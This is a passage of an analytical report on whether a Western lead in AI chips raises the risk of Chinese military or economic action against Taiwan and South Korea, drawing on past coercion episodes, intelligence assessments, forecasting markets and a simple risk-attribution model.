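The United States and South Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in October 1953. Each agreed to treat an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area as a danger to itself, and to respond in accordance with its constitutional processes. The treaty does not automatically commit the United States to war, but about 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, many of them near the chip factories. Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex, one of the largest memory plants in the world, is in the same city as Osan Air Base and Camp Humphreys, the largest American base overseas. China could hope that Washington would stay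 out of a war over Taiwan, but it would have little reason to expect that if it fired missiles at Pyeongtaek.

China would also be attacking one of its main suppliers. AMRO reports that China, including Hong Kong, has bought around 60 percent of South Korea's semiconductor exports over the past decade. Those exports reached a record $173.4 billion in 2025, or 24.4 percent of all South Korean exports. If China's share held steady, chips sold to China made up about 15 percent of the country's total exports. Both countries would suffer if the trade stopped, though Chinese factories put some of these chips into products for sale elsewhere.

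### Korean factories on Chinese soil

Samsung and SK Hynix also make a large share of their memory in China. AMRO cites these industry estimates:

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones | 35–40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND flash, used for storage | 35–37% |
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash | 30–40% |

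South Korean memory chip factories in China supply Chinese electronics makers and employ Chinese workers, so Beijing has a good reason to keep them running. But Beijing could also hurt South Korea without using military force by cutting the factories' power, delaying their customs clearance or taking them over.

American policy is slowly making these plants less valuable to China. The plants need American tools to modernise, and Samsung and SK Hynix could import many of those tools under a standing exemption, called validated end-user status, until Washington withdrew it in August 2025. Washington then issued annual licences for 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*. Notebookcheck reported that the aim was to keep the plants running but stop them from expanding or upgrading. The Diplomat (2025) expected both companies to move some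 production back to South Korea.

This is a smaller version of the lost-restraint argument. As the plants age and Chinese companies take over their customers, China will lose less from a break with South Korea. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research. If China no longer needed Korean memory, it would be freer to put economic pressure on Seoul, but it would still have no obvious reason to invade or bomb South Korea.

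### Economic coercion: THAAD and Hanwha Ocean

In July 2016 Seoul and Washington announced that they would deploy an American missile-defence battery, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), in South Korea. They said it was meant to defend against North Korea. Beijing objected mainly to the battery's powerful radar, fearing that it could track Chinese missiles and so weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

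China never formally announced sanctions. Instead it took a series of measures that it could deny or explain in other ways:

- Travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea in March 2017. Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017.
- Inspectors closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided land for the battery, usually citing fire safety. Lotte later sold the chain.
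- Korean pop concerts, television dramas and games largely disappeared from the Chinese market.
- Electric cars with Korean batteries missed out on Chinese subsidies.

The Hyundai Research Institute, a think tank in Seoul, estimated in May 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year (about $7.5 billion), or about 0.5 percent of its GDP. It put China's loss at 1.1 trillion won, about 0.01 percent of Chinese GDP.

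Beijing left memory chips alone because its own electronics factories needed them, and South Korea's total exports to China rose in 2017. This suggests that China chooses measures that do little harm to its own economy. It could now add some that were not available then. In *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, Downing (2026) explains that China's proposed controls would require a licence to export a wafer-bonding method useful for advanced flash memory. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly licensed patents for this method from YMTC, China's leading flash maker. Beijing could delay or refuse approval without interrupting chip shipments.

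The THAAD dispute ended in October 2017 with the battery still in place. Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, membership of an American missile-defence network or a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. Beijing had thought the battery threatened its nuclear forces, and it responded by closing supermarkets and cancelling tours. This is useful evidence because one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it could also threaten nuclear forces. But a single battery changed the military balance only slightly, so the case does not show how China would react to something it considered much more dangerous.

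In October 2025 China punished Hanwha Ocean, a large South Korean shipbuilder, for its ties to American industrial policy. Its parent group had bought a shipyard in Philadelphia and become central to South Korea's promise to help rebuild American shipbuilding. On 14 October, the day new American port fees on Chinese ships took effect, China banned its companies and citizens from doing business with five of Hanwha Ocean's US-linked units. The commerce ministry accused the units of assisting the American investigation that had led to the fees. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce, China suspended the ban for a year from 10 November.

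The ban caused little immediate damage because the five units did little business in China. It was mostly a warning to other companies. SK Hynix, which is investing in Indiana and supplies Nvidia, would be an obvious target if Beijing applied the same reasoning to AI. It also has far more to lose in China than Hanwha Ocean did.

China did not threaten force over chips in any of these disputes. The closest thing to a military threat came in March 2017, when Luo Yuan, a retired general, wrote in a Chinese newspaper that China could destroy the THAAD site with a surgical strike. Luo did not speak for the government, and the target he proposed was a radar, not a chip factory.

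### Seoul's policy on chip controls

South Korea complies with American controls and bargains for exceptions, but it has not adopted controls on chipmaking equipment as broad as those of Japan and the Netherlands. Washington exempted those two countries, but not South Korea, from parts of its December 2024 equipment rules because they had comparable controls of their own.

Much of Seoul's effort has gone into protecting its chipmakers' plants in China. Seoul argued that China already had the fairly basic technology involved and that restricting upgrades would only help Chinese competitors, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*. Korean officials considered the annual licences workable but bureaucratic, Notebookcheck reported. In its trade and investment deal with Seoul, Washington also promised that Korean chips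 would face terms no worse than those of South Korea's major competitors.

The arrangement looks less secure than it did at the start of 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that in early November Washington was holding back approval of American tools for the Dalian plant. That put pressure on SK Hynix's proposed investment in New York, which faced a year-end deadline for tax incentives.

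The November 2026 rules created another problem for Korean companies. Washington treats chips made with relatively advanced processes as restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. Previously, a packaging company on an approved list could show this by verifying that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Six of the 24 companies on the list are Korean. ETNews (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that the new rules end this option for chip designers based in China, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, among other places, because Chinese buyers could use front companies there. The newspaper warned that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms could lose business.

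Seoul's caution probably lowers its risk of Chinese retaliation, because Beijing can see that Washington is imposing most of these restrictions. If South Korea began restricting sales to China on its own initiative, it would be a more likely target. Even then, unlike Taiwan's chip controls, its restrictions would not touch on China's sovereignty.

### Pressure in the Yellow Sea

China and South Korea have never agreed on a boundary between their exclusive economic zones in the Yellow Sea. Under a fisheries agreement that took effect in 2001, both countries' boats may fish in a shared area in the middle, called the Provisional Measures Zone. China has installed two large steel fish-farming cages there, in 2018 and 2024, and a converted oil rig that it calls a management platform. South Korean critics suspect that China is building up a claim to the area, much as it did in the South China Sea.

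In February 2025 Chinese vessels kept a South Korean research ship from inspecting the structures. That May, China declared parts of the zone closed to shipping during a military exercise. But it has also made small concessions. President Lee Jae-myung raised the structures with Xi in Beijing in January 2026, and later that month China began moving the platform out.

A collision or a shooting in the Yellow Sea could start a crisis, but China would struggle to coerce the chip industry from the sea, because memory chips are light and valuable enough to go by air. China could harass tankers bound for the gas terminals at Incheon and Pyeongtaek, but South Korea also has large ports on its southern and eastern coasts, and nuclear reactors provide nearly a third of its electricity. Fighting in the Yellow Sea would also disrupt Qingdao, Tianjin and Dalian, which are among China's most important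 ports. Beijing is more likely to use the sea to punish Seoul for a decision on something else, such as helping the United States in a war over Taiwan.

### How a war over Taiwan could spread to Korea

The Atlantic Council's *The United States and its allies must be ready to deter* (2023) concludes that a major war between the United States and China would probably spread to Korea unless the fighting was limited and ended quickly. Markus Garlauskas, formerly the top US intelligence analyst on North Korea, led the study, which used workshops and interviews to examine a possible war between 2027 and 2032.

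South Korea could be drawn into the war in several ways. China might strike American bases there because they are so close, even if the forces at those bases had stayed out of the fighting. According to the study, a US Army missile based in South Korea should be able to reach the outskirts of Beijing and Shanghai in that period. China might also fire over the peninsula at bases in Japan. Its shorter-range missiles would have to take that path, and using aircraft and longer-range missiles from further south instead would give American and Japanese defenders more warning. South Korea could enter the war after missiles crossed its airspace.

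North Korea might also attack while American forces were busy. According to the study, a joint plan between Beijing and Pyongyang is unlikely because they deeply distrust each other. But Pyongyang could act alone, because it saw an opportunity or because it mistook American reinforcements for preparations to attack it. China could also encourage it to attack in order to tie down American and South Korean troops. North Korea would probably hesitate at first, according to the study, since a failed attack could end its regime and nobody would know who was going to win.

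Beijing has strong reasons to keep South Korea out of the war. One expert at the workshops said that fighting the United States, Japan and South Korea at once could be Beijing's "nightmare scenario". According to the study, it is plausible that China would attack bases in Japan but initially spare those in South Korea. The study's prediction that the war would spread therefore applies mostly if China fails to win quickly.

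Garlauskas has kept to this view. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence is Crumbling in Korea* (2024) argues that confidence in deterrence on the peninsula rests on outdated assumptions, and Garlauskas (2025) restates the two-front warning in *Toplines*. A later Atlantic Council report drew on two tabletop exercises called Guardian Tiger. Because overlapping groups of people produced these publications, they should count as one informed opinion maintained over several years rather than several independent findings. The Defense Post's *The US Can’t Fight Two Wars in East Asia* objects to the proposed response, arguing that the United States should prioritize one war instead of assuming that it can be ready for both.

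North Korea's position has also changed since the 2023 study. It signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and sent troops to fight against Ukraine. Russian support might make North Korea bolder, and it gives China even less control over what North Korea does.

Chips play no part in these routes to war. The study lists Taiwan, the South China Sea and the Senkaku Islands as possible reasons for China to use force. A Western lead in AI would endanger South Korea mainly by making a war over Taiwan more likely. To use invented numbers, if the lead raised the chance of such a war by two percentage points over ten years, and half of such wars spread to Korea, it would add one percentage point to South Korea's risk. A direct attack over memory chips would need a 1% chance of happening to add as much, which is hard to believe given the treaty, the troops and the lack of any territorial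 claim.

China could still disrupt the memory factories in Pyeongtaek without targeting them. An attack on nearby Osan Air Base or Camp Humphreys would put missiles, interceptors and falling debris over the city, and memory production needs steady power and extremely clean air. Such an attack could halt a large part of the world's HBM supply.

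## Intelligence assessments, surveys and forecasts

US intelligence agencies think China has no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and most forecasters consider a blockade more likely than an invasion. Published forecasts imply annual risks of 2 to 19 percent, depending on the question and who answers it. These figures cover action taken for any reason, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from the West's lead in chips.

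### The 2026 US threat assessment

In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which looks mainly at the year ahead, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no deadline for unification. The agencies wrote that Beijing would "probably" spend 2026 preparing for eventual unification without a conflict. By their standards, "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, so this was not a confident prediction. They gave no number for the risk of war.

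The agencies said that in deciding whether to use force, Beijing would almost certainly consider factors including its military's readiness, Taiwan's actions, and whether the United States would intervene. They also said that a war would disrupt chip supplies and that China wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, but they did not connect either chips or AI to a Chinese decision to attack.

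This omission is more informative than the silence of Chinese officials, because the agencies had no reason to hide such a motive and they made a similar argument about space. They predicted that stronger American satellite networks would create a security dilemma for rivals and would probably push them towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. They also wrote that Chinese leaders try to reduce tension with Washington when doing so gives them time to strengthen China's position, so those leaders presumably do not expect that position to weaken with time.

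### What the 2027 goal means

The idea that 2027 is a dangerous year comes largely from two American officials. Fox News traces the "Davidson window" to a 2021 warning from the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi had told the military to be ready to invade successfully by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean China would attack that year (Hobepappel, 2026), but many people took 2027 as a date for war.

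Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that the new assessment contradicts this common reading. The assessment is compatible with what Burns actually said, since a military can be ordered to be ready by a certain date without planning to fight then. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's late-2025 view also concerned readiness, with China preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. If China succeeds, a later scare about American AI would be more dangerous, because Chinese leaders would have an invasion force they trusted.

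Analysts disagree about whether the agencies were right. Hobepappel thinks the threat fell in early 2026 because of changes in the Chinese military's leadership and in Taiwan's politics, and doubts that China will attack in 2027, 2028 or perhaps even 2029. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts considered the agencies' judgement about 2027 faulty.

A more important criticism for the chip question is that the judgement is narrow. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the unclassified analysis is limited to an invasion, and The National Interest (2026) complains that the agencies hedge on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. China could instead use a blockade or missiles to cut off America's AI chips. The agencies' prediction for 2026 covers those too, but their statement about 2027 does not.

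### What forecasters expect

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* reviewed forecasts and scenarios by other analysts and found that all considered an invasion less likely than a blockade. The scenario writers doubted that China was yet able to both occupy the island and decisively defeat an American intervention.

On Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, 886 people had by mid-November 2025 answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023) had 90 forecasters.

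RAND runs its own forecasting platform. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* covers the next six months, and its *Forecasted Questions* shows the consensus answer in mid-December 2025. Benzinga (2025) reported prices from Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting market, on 30 December. The last column of the table gives each forecast as a constant annual risk, calculated with the same formula as for the historical rivalries.

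| Platform | Event | Forecast | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack by 25 May 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | 12% |
| Polymarket | Blockade by June 2026 | 10% | 19% |
| Polymarket | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 12% | 12% |

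RAND's forecasters gave a probability one-tenth as high as that of Polymarket's bettors for nearly the same six months. RAND's probability should have been higher, because its question covered more kinds of attack. Different definitions probably explain little of the gap. Polymarket counted any restriction, by threat or use of force, of foreign commercial traffic at Taiwan's main ports or airports, but excluded exercises.

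Neither event happened, which slightly favours the RAND forecast. People who put the chance at 1 percent gave a quiet six months a 99 percent probability, and people who put it at 10 percent gave it 90 percent, so the outcome should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of 1.1.

Betting markets can also overprice unlikely events, because traders who bet against such events have to tie up money for a small return. This cannot explain the whole price here, because someone who bet against an invasion in 2026 at 88 cents on the dollar would make about 14 percent in a year if none happened, much more than a savings account pays.

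Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) covers a smaller operation, an unauthorised landing of Chinese military personnel on the Pratas Islands, a Taiwan-held outpost in the South China Sea. In March 2026, forecasters gave a 23 percent chance that Taiwan would, by the end of the year, publicly accuse China of such a landing. A landing there would be serious, but it would not affect the supply of chips.

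Forecasters see much less danger for South Korea than for Taiwan. In November 2025, 38 people on Metaculus put the chance that China would invade any country other than Taiwan before 2030 at 3 percent. The chance for South Korea alone must be lower, although missile strikes on its memory factories might not count as an invasion.

### Did the odds move with chip decisions?

Polymarket's odds of a blockade by June 2026 peaked at 24 percent on 18 October 2025. That was 18 days after Washington issued the affiliates rule and nine days after Beijing expanded its rare-earth controls. The odds had fallen to 17 percent by about the end of November, after the two governments suspended those measures, and to 10 percent by 30 December, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales.

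This is the pattern one would expect if chip disputes raised the risk of war, but the odds would have fallen somewhat anyway because less time remained before the deadline. If the daily risk had stayed the same after 18 October, the odds would have dropped to about 18 percent by 30 December. The truce also covered much more than chips, so the rest of the fall could reflect better relations in general. Benzinga did not link the prices to chip decisions.

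The Metaculus forecast of an invasion before 2028 also fell, from 12 percent in late October 2025 to 10 percent in mid-November. The October figure comes from an earlier copy of the question from casens.

The blockade question shows no such pattern. At the end of December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of a blockade before 2030 and 50 percent before 2035. In January 2025 the figures were 40 and 60 percent. The longer forecast had risen to 70 percent by June, and neither changed between June and November, despite the H20's return to the market and the dispute over the affiliates rule. But the number of forecasters also stayed at 90, so few people may have been paying attention. Because the group was so small, a few new answers could also have caused the jump in January.

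Even if forecasters pay close attention, their forecasts might not show an effect of plausible size. If a new round of controls raised the risk of an attack by a quarter, RAND's six-month forecast should rise from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, which the site would still display as 1 percent. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion before 2028 should rise from 10 to about 12 percent, but it had just moved by that much in about three weeks, for reasons nobody can identify.

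### The share of the risk due to chips

A 2.5 percent annual risk of war could mean that chips make no difference at all. It could also mean that the risk would be 2 percent without fears about chips, and that those fears raise it by a quarter. In that case they add half a percentage point a year. More generally, if the risk without chip fears is *b* and the fears multiply it by *m*, they add

*b* × (*m* − 1),

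and their share of the total is (*m* − 1)/*m*. The table starts from a 2 percent annual risk.

| Multiplier | Total annual risk | Added each year (percentage points) | Share of total | Added over ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6% | −0.4 | – | −3.4 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 9% | 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 20% | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 33% | 8.0 |
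| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0 | 50% | 15.2 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 4.0 | 67% | 27.8 |

The first row is included because a chip lead could reduce the overall risk of Chinese military action, even if it frightens Beijing. A lead might also improve Taiwan's defences or make Washington more willing to protect the island. Someone deciding on chip policy needs to know the net effect.

The estimated effect of chip fears depends as much on the starting forecast as on the multiplier. Published forecasts already include any such effect, so it has to be calculated as a share of the total. If chip fears multiply the risk by 1.25, they account for a fifth of the total. That is 0.4 percentage points a year if RAND's forecasters are right about the overall risk, and 2.4 points if the Metaculus forecasters are right about a blockade.

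The shares of war risk attributed to different causes need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose some wars would happen only if a crisis over Taiwanese independence coincided with alarm about American AI. Removing either cause would prevent those wars, so they count fully toward both causes' shares. Chips could therefore account for more than 20 percent of the risk even if Taiwan's politics accounts for 80 percent.

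The estimated effect of a Western chip lead also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If alarm about AI only made a war happen sooner, the lead could add several percentage points to the probability of war by 2030 and nothing to the probability by 2035.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast comes closer to measuring the effect because forecasters estimate the probability of war both if an event happens and if it does not. In an example on another subject, Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, the 19 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of an invasion if China renounced force and 41 percent if it did not.

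A Chinese government willing to renounce force would probably already be less interested in invading, so the 31-point gap partly reflects those intentions and overstates how much safer Taiwan would be because of the statement itself. A question about chip controls would have the same problem as the studies of sanctions, because Washington is more likely to tighten controls when relations are already bad.

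Forecasters could reduce the problem by answering just before a decision that could go either way, such as a close vote in Congress on chip sales. Their estimates would still need to be precise to a fraction of a percentage point, and few people can judge such small differences reliably.

Exercises could test the mechanism more directly by giving different groups of players the same Taiwan crisis, with and without a large American lead in AI. RAND's Day After AGI exercises suggest that beliefs about AI would affect players' choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought whoever got AGI first would have an advantage favoured a more aggressive response by the US government, bypassing its usual procedures. Those participants were recommending American policy, so the result is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do.

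### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives one of the few numerical estimates of how China might react to American AI. It is easy to mistake for a forecast of war over Taiwan. The 2025 article assesses the claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. Delaney divides the claim into three steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

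- **70 percent:** China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.
- **60 percent:** China acts to prevent this, and its actions delay American AI by at least six months.
- **60 percent:** the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that China forces the United States to slow down. This excludes cases in which China attacks and Washington refuses to yield. The first two steps alone give 42 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance that sabotage causes a serious delay without making the United States back down. War would presumably be most likely in those cases.

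Most of the sabotage Delaney considers would also fall well short of war. Delaney's list ranges from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centres, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear weapons, but does not include attacks on chip factories in Taiwan. Delaney thinks the options become much less likely as they become more severe.

By Delaney's reasoning, a larger American lead in chips makes Chinese sabotage more likely. China might see no need for sabotage if it expected to copy American advances quickly, but with far less compute it might be unable to compete even with the same models. Estimating the risk to Taiwan would also require the probability that China, if it acted, would attack the island's factories instead of hacking data centres in the United States. If it did so in one in twenty cases, the overall probability of an attack on the factories would be about 2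 percent, but the one in twenty is invented, and hacking would be far less risky for Beijing than bombing.

Delaney mentions Taiwan only as a possible cause of attacks on American AI. Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.
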